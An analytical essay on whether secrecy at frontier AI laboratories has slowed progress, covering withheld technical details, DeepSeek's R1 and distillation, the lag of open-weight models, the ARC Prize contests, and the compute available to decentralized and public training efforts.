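OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, architecture, data sources and training compute. The GPT-4 technical report, released in March 2023, left out all of these, along with the hardware and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It did disclose that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs with up to 10,000 times less compute. But its chart of the results showed compute only relative to GPT-4's total, so other laboratories could learn that the prediction had worked but not how large a model to build.

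Google became more secretive at about the same time. Its 2022 paper on PaLM gave the number of parameters and described the architecture, but in its May 2023 report on PaLM 2, Google withheld the model's size and architectural details.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had also restricted what its researchers could publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," said one researcher quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

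Researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work that made its own models look bad, according to Sherwood News. That could do more harm than a six-month wait, because other laboratories may waste time repeating failures they never hear about. These claims come from insiders, not a published policy, and DeepMind continued to publish other research.

### Chollet's estimate of the damage

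In June 2024 Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He gave two reasons, which *Is AI about to enter a period of stagnation* (2024) reproduces. He said OpenAI had caused frontier labs to stop publishing their research, and had set off a rush into large language models that drew resources away from everything else. He thought progress had been faster in 2015 and 2016, when there were about a thousandth as many researchers, because they were exploring more directions.

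The field could not already have lost five years when Chollet spoke, 15 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Even if all progress had stopped on the day of the release, an open field would have needed to make five years of progress in those 15 months, four times the usual rate. His estimate makes more sense as a forecast that researchers will spend years on language models, find that the models fall short, and then have to return to the ideas they neglected.

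The claim that closed research delayed general intelligence by 5 to 10 years implies that general intelligence is still quite far away. If it arrived in 2030, the claim would mean that an open field could have built it between 2020 and 2025. Few people would accept that, and the first half of that period came before the GPT-4 report.

Measured progress has also sped up since the laboratories stopped publishing, with Epoch's index rising almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. This counts against a large slowdown, but it doesn't show how fast progress would have been with open publication. Companies were also spending much more on compute, and the field might have sped up even more if they had shared their methods. Chollet, who considers language models an "off-ramp" from the path to AGI, could object that the index mostly measures what those models do well.

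Chollet's second reason, that researchers crowded into one approach, doesn't depend on secrecy. Researchers can do this when everything is public, as many did after Google published the transformer. Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest suggests that early sharing can reduce the number of approaches people try. Chollet did not say how much he blamed each cause, so even if he is right about the total delay, more openness might have prevented only part of it.

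### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1. The company disclosed that it had trained the model to reason at length using reinforcement learning, and published the charts that Ord later analysed. But it withheld the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and a detailed paper 130 days later, on 20 January 2025.

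DeepSeek reported that R1 roughly matched the finished version of o1 on the AIME mathematics contest, scoring 79.8% against 79.2%. R1 did worse than o1 on graduate-level science questions, with 71.5% against 75.7%.

The central method was fairly simple. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training makes each one more or less likely in proportion to

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

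Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer is valued at +1.7 and each wrong one at −0.6. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely. This method raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0% without examples of human reasoning in that stage. DeepSeek had published the method in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, so it already had an important part of what it needed.

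Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models for distillation. DeepSeek later said it had not done so deliberately, but that the web pages used to train its base model could contain text generated by OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't tell how much that text helped. DeepSeek is less likely to have copied o1's reasoning, because OpenAI had hidden it. Moonshot announced a comparable reasoning model in the same week as R1, which suggests that several companies were close to the same result.

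DeepSeek's experiments show how effective distillation can be. The company used R1 to help produce about 800,000 training examples, then trained smaller models on them. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics exam, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same base model with reinforcement learning instead. A company that sells access to a strong model may therefore help competitors catch up, even if it publishes nothing about how it trained the model.

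### Other ways that secrets spread

Researchers also take methods with them when they change employers. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's eight designers, left Google for OpenAI and worked on o1. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. California, where many leading laboratories are based, makes it hard for employers to stop staff from joining a competitor.

Fortune (2026) reported figures from the research firm Zeki showing that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers suggested that DeepMind's limits on publication may have made it less attractive to scientists. If so, DeepMind's attempt to protect its methods may have led some of the people who know them to leave. The suggestion fits Bostrom's argument that researchers value being able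 to publish, though people also change jobs for money and other reasons.

Other groups may also find a secret method for themselves. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 AI models attempted a version of the nanoGPT speedrun without internet access. They had to improve the optimiser so that a small model reached the target loss in as few training steps as possible. The baseline needed 3,290 steps, and people had reduced that to 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 got it down to 2,726 in about nine days, closing 82% of the gap.

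Almost all the models found the same successful ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. Their training data probably included many of those ideas, so this did not test whether they could discover them from scratch. It does suggest that a secret is hard to keep if it is mainly a good combination of published methods, though a fundamentally new idea could stay secret longer.

A lead can also last longer when competitors need a very large computer. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero cost little compared with DeepSeek's pre-training. By contrast, Meta had to pay for an enormous pre-training run, as well as learn how to build the model, to produce Llama 3.1. It came out about 16 months after GPT-4 and was the first open-weight model that many people considered comparable.

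These intervals make it hard to attribute a five-year delay to secrecy alone. If outsiders took four months to reproduce each hidden method, a delay of that length would require 15 such methods, each needed before researchers could start on the next. But we can only count the secrets that came out. A laboratory could still be hiding an important idea, or someone might have missed a discovery because a vital clue was secret.

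### How far open-weight models trail

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best models overall, with an average gap of about 7 points on its index. Its May 2026 update, covering the period since January, put them four months and 8 points behind the best closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a similar lag on a different index, where Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

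Some abilities take longer to reach open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 these models were 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best of them in that area. They were also about 7 months behind on a visual test that used photographs of furniture assembly.

The four-month average may make open models seem closer than they are. It measures the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score, but by the time the open model matches it, the best closed model has usually moved further ahead. When GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, Anthropic's Fable 5 had already scored 60. Epoch's 8-point gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At the recent rate of about 15 points a year, making up 8 points would take just over six months.

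Individual scores are also imprecise. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, with an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, with a range of about 151 to 161. The average lag across many models is therefore more reliable than the lag between any two of them.

Benchmark scores may not show when a model becomes useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it received. That claim is too sweeping to take literally, but they consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic so much revenue. If they are right, these newer open models are more serious competitors than R1 was.

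### Do open models advance the frontier?

Open-weight models usually reach a given level of ability after a closed model has, and they can often do so with less compute. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.5 a score of 148, with an estimated 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training compute. GPT-5 had scored 150 almost six months earlier with about 11 times as much compute, although Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Better methods, distillation or both could explain the difference in compute.

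The gap between open and closed models also depends on what companies choose to release. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5. gpt-oss-120b scored 141 on Epoch's index, 9 points below GPT-5. Meta, which had released the weights of its Llama models, offered its 2026 model Muse Spark only as a service. Part of the lag therefore comes from companies keeping their best models closed rather than from the limits of open research.

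Open work has still supplied methods that could advance the frontier. Muon was first used in a small public contest, and within nine months it was used in some of the largest open-weight models. DeepSeek's paper on R1 gave other researchers a working method for reinforcement learning and described two approaches that had failed. Open weights also let outsiders run experiments that they otherwise could not, such as Zhao's study of how chance affects new abilities in Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

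Outsiders can't easily tell how much these methods have helped the most capable closed models, because their developers rarely disclose what they use. Jordan later joined OpenAI, so the company could easily learn about Muon, but his move doesn't show that OpenAI used it to train Astra. If closed laboratories use such methods, open research can speed up progress at the frontier even while open-weight models remain months behind. The exchange is less equal than it was in 2018, when Google and OpenAI could each build on the other's latest paper. DeepSeek publishes methods that closed laboratories can read, but has to work out most of theirs for itself.

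## The ARC contests as a comparison of the two routes

Chollet, who blamed closed laboratories for delaying general intelligence, also helped set up a public trial of open research. Contestants attempt his ARC puzzles with little compute and must publish their methods, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic test their most expensive models on similar puzzles.

### How the puzzles work

An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. One hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right within two attempts. Here is a simple made-up task, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

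| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 0 3 0<br>0 0 0<br>0 0 5 | 0 0 0<br>0 0 0<br>0 3 5 |
| Second example | 2 0 0<br>2 0 7<br>0 0 0 | 0 0 0<br>2 0 0<br>2 0 7 |
| New grid | 4 0 6<br>0 0 0<br>4 1 0 | ? |

Both examples fit the rule that coloured cells fall until they land on the floor or on another cell. "Everything moves down one row" fits only the second, because in the first the 3 falls two rows and the 5 stays put. Under the falling rule, the bottom row of the answer is 4 1 6, with the other 4 resting on the first.

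Real tasks use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, and each has its own rule. They need no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children pick up early, such as counting and recognising objects. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, often combines several rules in one task, and people take about 300 seconds per task, up from about 30 on ARC-AGI-1. In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal.

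### Why Chollet expected scaling to fail

In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how many it has. He designed ARC so that memorised answers would not help, giving each task a new rule and only a few examples.

Ordinary language models performed much as he expected. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models without step-by-step reasoning still did poorly in March 2026.

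In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC at about $20 per task, then 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. If cost rose in proportion to compute, the second run cost about $3,400 per task. Chollet had thought language models were leading the field away from general intelligence, but he accepted that o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks and that people would have to revise their expectations of AI. He and his colleagues later ranked the invention of o3's kind of reasoning alongside that of the transformer.

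He attributed o3's success to a new method rather than to scale. OpenAI had built a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and he argued that a bigger GPT-4o would still have failed. A supporter of scaling could reply that the new method also needed a great deal of compute. The result best fits the weaker version of the scaling hypothesis, in which ideas are necessary and compute makes them effective. It counts somewhat against the openness claim, because a closed laboratory succeeded first, although OpenAI was building on research into written-out reasoning that others had published in 2022.

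### The contest's terms

Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize Foundation in 2024 to run the contests. One of its stated goals is to "accelerate the discovery of AGI", and it requires contestants to release their code and methods before they receive an official private score. Entries run without internet access, which rules out commercial services such as GPT and Claude, but contestants may use open-weight models. In 2026 each ARC-AGI-3 entry gets one graphics card for nine hours.

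MindsAI had the top score in 2024, 55.5%, but was ineligible for first prize under the publication rule because it chose not to release its method. The prize went to a team called the ARChitects, which scored 53.5%. Neither team reached the 85% needed for the grand prize. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 for the first entry to score 100%.

ARC Prize keeps three sets of test puzzles. Anyone can study the public set. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which run on their makers' servers, so those puzzles could leak. It reserves the private set for contest entries that run offline. Scores from different sets are therefore only roughly comparable.

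### Results in 2024 and 2025

In an open contest in 2020, a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations scored about 20%. By 2024 the best contest score on ARC-AGI-1 was 33%. That year's contest had 1,430 teams, and its main advance was *test-time training*, in which a program adjusts a model's parameters on the examples in each new puzzle before answering.

A second leaderboard that year let outsiders use commercial models and about 1,000 times more compute. ARC Prize (2024) was surprised that scores on this leaderboard "tracked closely" with those in the restricted contest. The extra compute had helped little with the methods outsiders then had. OpenAI announced o3 later the same month.

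The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2 and attracted 1,455 teams. The winner, a team from Nvidia called NVARC, scored 24% at $0.20 per task. It trained a model with 4 billion parameters on artificially generated puzzles and extended the ARChitects' published method. When ARC Prize (2025) published the results, the best commercial model it had verified was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task.

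Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026, at about $14 per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% later that month, at about $1 per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost only about five times as much per task as NVARC and solved three times as many puzzles.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined NVARC with AlexNot, which uses no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. The combination scored 31.5% on the 2026 contest leaderboard. AlexNot alone solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per task. The path from the ARChitects to NVARC to Case and Danger shows how publication lets one team build on another's work.

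### From below 1% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 score measures how many moves a system needs compared with a person. For each level it completes, it earns

(human moves / its own moves)<sup>2</sup>,

up to a cap. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that needs twice as many moves earns 25%, and one that needs ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels carry more weight. Only moves in the game count, so a system can think for as long as it likes without losing points.

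This is another harsh metric, but it wasn't the only cause of the low scores at launch. ARC Prize planned to stop a system once it had used five times as many moves as a human. A system that finished every level just within that limit would score 4%, so a score below 1% means the model failed outright on most of the test, weighted by level.

The best commercial model scored 0.37% in March 2026. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs by two later models that also scored below 1%. The models often identified what one control did but failed to work out the rest of the game, or confused it with a familiar game, as when GPT-5.5 mistook one game for the arcade game Breakout.

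By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. On 3 September, a little over five months after the test's launch, Astra scored 62.7%, the score a system would get by finishing every level in about 26% more moves than the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them.

Open systems had far less compute. ARC Prize (2026) gave first prize at the June milestone to The Duck, a Tufa Labs system in which an open-weight model from Alibaba plays by writing and running Python code. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists The Duck's score on the hidden contest games as 1.21% and reports 16.53% for Banwait's own system, Sarbloh. A second milestone closed on 30 September, and the final results are due on 4 December 2026, so the 2026 open scores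 are provisional.

| Test and date | Open system | Puzzles and cost | Commercial model | Puzzles and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2024 | 53.5% (ARChitects) | Private; contest hardware | 87.5% (o3 preview) | Semi-private; about $3,400 a task |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | 24.0% (NVARC) | Private; $0.20 a task | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) | Semi-private; $2.20 a task |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2026 | 31.5% (Case and Danger) | Contest leaderboard; contest hardware | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think) | Semi-private; about $14 a task |
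| ARC-AGI-3, June and July 2026 | 1.2% (The Duck) | Hidden games; one GPU for nine hours | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) | Semi-private; cost not listed |
| ARC-AGI-3, from September 2026 | 16.5% (Sarbloh, self-reported) | Hidden games; one GPU for nine hours | 62.7% (Astra) | Semi-private; about $475 a game |

The last figure divides Astra's total cost of $26,098 by the 55 semi-private games that *Schema* (2026) lists.

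Sarbloh gives its model a picture of the board and a list of objects, walls and distances calculated by ordinary code. Banwait chose this design after testing Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of one game. The model failed after 200 to 300 moves when it had only a grid of numbers. It needed 12 to 24 moves with a picture, and 6 when it also had the calculated facts and could run code, compared with about 10 for a person. Banwait ran the comparison only once, so it is weak evidence. Tufa Labs reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that hand-made tools hurt its model and better base models helped.

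Sarbloh also used a newer and larger Alibaba model than The Duck did, so some of the increase from 1.21% to 16.53% may have come from Alibaba's training rather than a contestant's idea.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

The clearest case for ideas over scale is Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which won first prize for papers in the 2025 contest. It has about 7 million parameters, 1/25,000 as many as GPT-3. It scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 45% on ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-4o scored 5%.

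The model keeps a draft answer and a separate set of internal notes. A small network reads the puzzle, the draft and the notes, and updates the notes several times. It then uses them to improve the draft. The model can repeat this cycle up to 16 times. In the falling-cells puzzle, an early draft might leave the 6 hanging in the air, and a later cycle could correct it. Because every step uses the same network, the model gets more computation per answer without more parameters.

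Training at this size costs so little that many people can try variations. Vakde roughly matched its score in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* by training another small transformer for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model that trained and produced its answers in just over four hours on one H100 chip. CompressARC, a 2025 entry with 76,000 parameters, learns each puzzle from scratch with no other training data, and it solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1.

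These results show that, on one kind of problem, a good design can replace a great deal of general training. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, since a model trained only on grids can't write a letter or fix a program. The gains also shrink on harder puzzles. Cognizant's model scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 but 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Most of these small-model scores come from public puzzles, which researchers can study while they adjust their designs. The experiments also don't show whether the Tiny Recursive Model's method would help a frontier-size model.

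### How fair the comparison is

Compute is the largest difference between the two sides. At $3 per GPU-hour, a price within the range used earlier for Astra's training chips, a nine-hour contest run would cost $27. ARC Prize's test of Astra cost almost 1,000 times more, not counting the training run. Without an open project on a comparable budget, we can't tell from the commercial models' lead whether secrecy helped or hurt them.

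The two sides also share methods and materials, though unequally. Laboratories can read every winning entry and train on the public puzzles. OpenAI trained o3 on 75% of the public training set. Laboratories could also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from the successful reasoning, possibly millions of times. Chollet and colleagues suspect that ARC material has helped frontier models, deliberately or not. Gemini 3 used ARC's usual colours for the numbers in a grid, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The researchers could not say how much this familiarity raised its score. Contestants can generate puzzles too, as NVARC did, but can't afford nearly as many.

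Some of the best results combine the two routes. The start-up Poetiq openly published a method that has a closed commercial model propose a solution, check it and try again. With Gemini 3 Pro, the method raised the ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per task about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

Outside methods can also fail to carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Researchers working with Duke University built a *harness* (the software that connects a model to a test) for Claude Opus 4.6. The model scored 97.1% on an ARC-AGI-3 game the harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

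Even a general-purpose harness can change a model's score a lot. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, while its Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at lower cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that similar settings raised an earlier OpenAI model's score from 7.8% to 38.3%. The title of OpenAI's own post claims only a tripling, so the two scores may not cover the same games. Chollet considers such settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody designed them for the test. The Standard scores are still the better basis for comparing Astra with Opus 5, because a better memory system could otherwise be mistaken for a better model.

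The contest may also have helped the closed laboratories directly. In 2024 ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had changed their priorities to work on ARC, and had heard from several large companies with internal projects. If the published solutions helped these companies, the contest could have sped up progress without an open entry ever taking the lead, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much they learned from them.

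### Why the organisers do not call a high score AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It did not claim that Astra met this standard, even with a score of 99.9%. A few dozen games with simple graphics leave out most of what people learn to do. Case and Danger describe the original ARC puzzles as a test for the bare minimum of general reasoning.

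In December 2024, Chollet proposed a different sign of success, saying that AGI would have arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This explains why ARC Prize writes a new test whenever models master the old one. Each test can reveal a gap between AI and people, but a perfect score on any one version can't rule out other gaps.

The organisers have also underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 they wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction. Eight months later, Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. This is a limited kind of efficient adaptation, though winning a small game is not a paradigm-shifting innovation. The organisers had also expected ARC-AGI-3 to require new ideas, but OpenAI has not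 published enough about Astra's training for outsiders to tell whether it contains any.

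## Whether open projects can gather enough compute

No open project, in the ARC contests or elsewhere, has yet had a frontier-sized budget. To work at that scale, a project could try to borrow processors over the internet, ask a government or charity for a computer, or start from weights that a company has already paid to train.

### Why training needs fast connections

In ordinary training, each processor works on its own share of a batch of text and calculates how the parameters should change. The processors then average their results and all make the same adjustment before starting the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, processors exchange updates several times a second.

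Links inside a data centre carry tens to hundreds of gigabytes a second, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what that would mean for DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Sending every adjustment as a 32-bit number and receiving the average back would take

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

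for one update. V3 needed about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would take more than 5,000 years.

Breakdowns are the other difficulty, since one failed processor holds up all the rest. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give the example of Meta, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. Meta owned the machines and could restart from a saved copy, whereas a volunteer may switch off a computer and never rejoin the project.

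### DiLoCo, step by step

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reduced the communication by letting groups of processors work alone for long periods. The method, which they developed at Google DeepMind, repeats this cycle:

1. Every group, or worker, starts with the same copy of the model, whose parameters are θ.
2. Each worker trains its copy on its own share of the data, typically for 500 steps, without contacting the others.
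3. Worker i subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to get its total change, Δ<sub>i</sub> = θ − θ<sub>i</sub>.
4. The workers average these changes.
5. An outer optimiser uses the average to update the shared model, and every worker copies the result.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two workers lower it to 0.90 and 0.96. The average reduction is 0.07, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.93. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also uses momentum, so it lowers the parameter further if earlier rounds lowered it too. Momentum worked better than simple averaging in the experiments.

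With eight workers and a 150-million-parameter model, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 with 500 times less communication than ordinary training, which reached 15.30 with the same compute. (Perplexity is e<sup>loss</sup>, so lower is better.) Training one copy for eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

The largest model in these experiments had only 400 million parameters. Adding workers also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI calculates from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one worker to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 workers would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

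### Compressing the updates

Later projects also made each exchange smaller. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, used 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which cut the data sent to a quarter. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a version that uses 4 bits and sends different parts of the model at different times while the processors keep training.

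Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compressed the changes much further in *Covenant-72B*, using a method called SparseLoCo. It divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, 146 times as many. Each worker saves whatever it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so small changes that keep going in the same direction eventually become large enough to send.

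The workers exchanged updates every 30 steps and sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had sent everything at every step. Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication.

### The largest runs so far

Several of the best-known models from companies that promote distributed training started from another developer's model, and one of them was trained on a single cluster. The compute figures in this table come from the 6ND formula.

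| Model and developer | Parameters | Training | Compute (FLOP) | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | From scratch, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Internet |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | From scratch, 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Internet |
| Covenant-72B (Templar network) | 72 billion | From scratch, 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Internet |
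| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | From scratch, 500 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Internet |
| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect) | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning on Alibaba's QwQ-32B | Not comparable | Internet |
| Hermes 4.3 (Nous Research) | 36 billion | Post-training on ByteDance's Seed-OSS | Not comparable | Internet |
| INTELLECT-3 (Prime Intellect) | 106 billion | Post-training on Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air | Not comparable | One cluster |

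Covenant-72B, which its developers call the largest run of its kind, used about 1.5 times GPT-3's compute, six years after GPT-3. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B in the same tests. Llama 2 came out in 2023 and did better on most of the other tests, but Meta had trained it on nearly twice as many tokens. Earlier models trained over the internet were much weaker. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing. Nous Research described Consilience in *The Next Phase of Psyche* as a success at proving the method, and said it would now concentrate on performance.

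Anyone could join Covenant's run, so the organisers needed a way to reject useless or dishonest work. A validating program measured the model's loss before and after applying a participant's update. If the update reduced the loss more on random text than on the text assigned to that participant, the program gave a negative score, since the participant had probably copied someone else's work. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain. At least 70 took part, with an average of 17 contributing to each round. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which few hobbyists have.

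0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant's record, saying it trained a 107-billion-parameter model of its own in July 2025 over ordinary 1-gigabit connections. The number of parameters doesn't measure the size of a training run, because someone can train a huge model on very little text. The company has begun retraining the model in public and promises to release its weights and records, which would make the claim easier to check.

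Pluralis-8B comes closer to the idea of ordinary people pooling their computers. In DiLoCo every worker must hold the whole model, which rules out most home machines once the model is large. Pluralis instead divided the model's layers into seven stages and gave each machine one stage. Each batch of text passed through one machine per stage, and the system compressed the intermediate results about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most with consumer GPUs. Avraham and colleagues report that the run was 63% as efficient as training on Nvidia H100s in a data centre.

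### Reinforcement learning over the internet

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pre-training does. Most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which machines can do separately, and the attempts they send back are short pieces of text. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the first large experiment of this kind. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model, and such machines can use a version of the model a few updates out of date.

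Nous Research tested distributed post-training by training Hermes 4.3 twice, once in the usual way and once on 24 nodes in data centres connected by the internet. Nous Research reports in *Introducing Hermes 4.3* that the second version ran about as fast and did better on a set of tests. The two versions used different optimisers, so the difference in scores may have nothing to do with the network.

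Developers now put much of their extra compute into reinforcement learning, which could help open projects keep up. But Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on 512 GPUs in one cluster, even though it had already shown that the distributed method worked. A company that can rent a cluster may care more about avoiding the extra engineering than about using scattered machines.

### How far internet training could grow

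Suppose 10,000 people each contribute a processor that sustains 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP a second, about what a good gaming card can manage, for 90 days. The total is

10,000 × 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

That is eight times what Covenant-72B used, but less than a hundredth of Epoch's estimate of about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for xAI's Grok 4. Matching Grok 4 in 90 days would take about 1.3 million of these cards, even if distributed training wasted nothing. A sixfold loss from using so many DiLoCo workers would reduce the useful total for 10,000 people to about 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

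Epoch AI is more optimistic about the technology than about the supply of processors. It estimates that the largest training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. To judge whether that growth could last, Epoch looked at two existing networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP a second at its peak. A network that size could complete a run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days, similar to GPT-4. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware might support a run of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

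Epoch concluded that today's training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Reaching the upper end of that range would take as much investment as Bitcoin equipment attracts, and people buy that equipment to make money. A training network would need something to sell to attract that much investment, and it is hard to sell access to a model that anyone can download. Pluralis proposes opening the training to everyone but keeping the weights closed, with no participant ever holding the complete set, so that the contributors can own the model together and earn money from it.

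Leading companies can also use these methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across about a dozen company sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a version in which groups of chips keep training when another group fails. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, 16 loosely connected groups spent 86% of their time on useful work, compared with 40% for a single group that could drop its failed parts. Google's experiments on real hardware used only thousands of chips. If the method works with millions, it will help companies do even larger training runs, and open projects will need more compute to catch up.

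### What public computers have produced

BLOOM is the best-known model that an open collaboration has trained on a public machine. France gave the BigScience project time worth about €3 million on its Jean Zay supercomputer, where the model trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months in 2022. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens, which took about 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That was slightly more than GPT-3 used two years earlier, but less than a sixth of what Google used for PaLM, which was announced while BLOOM was still training.

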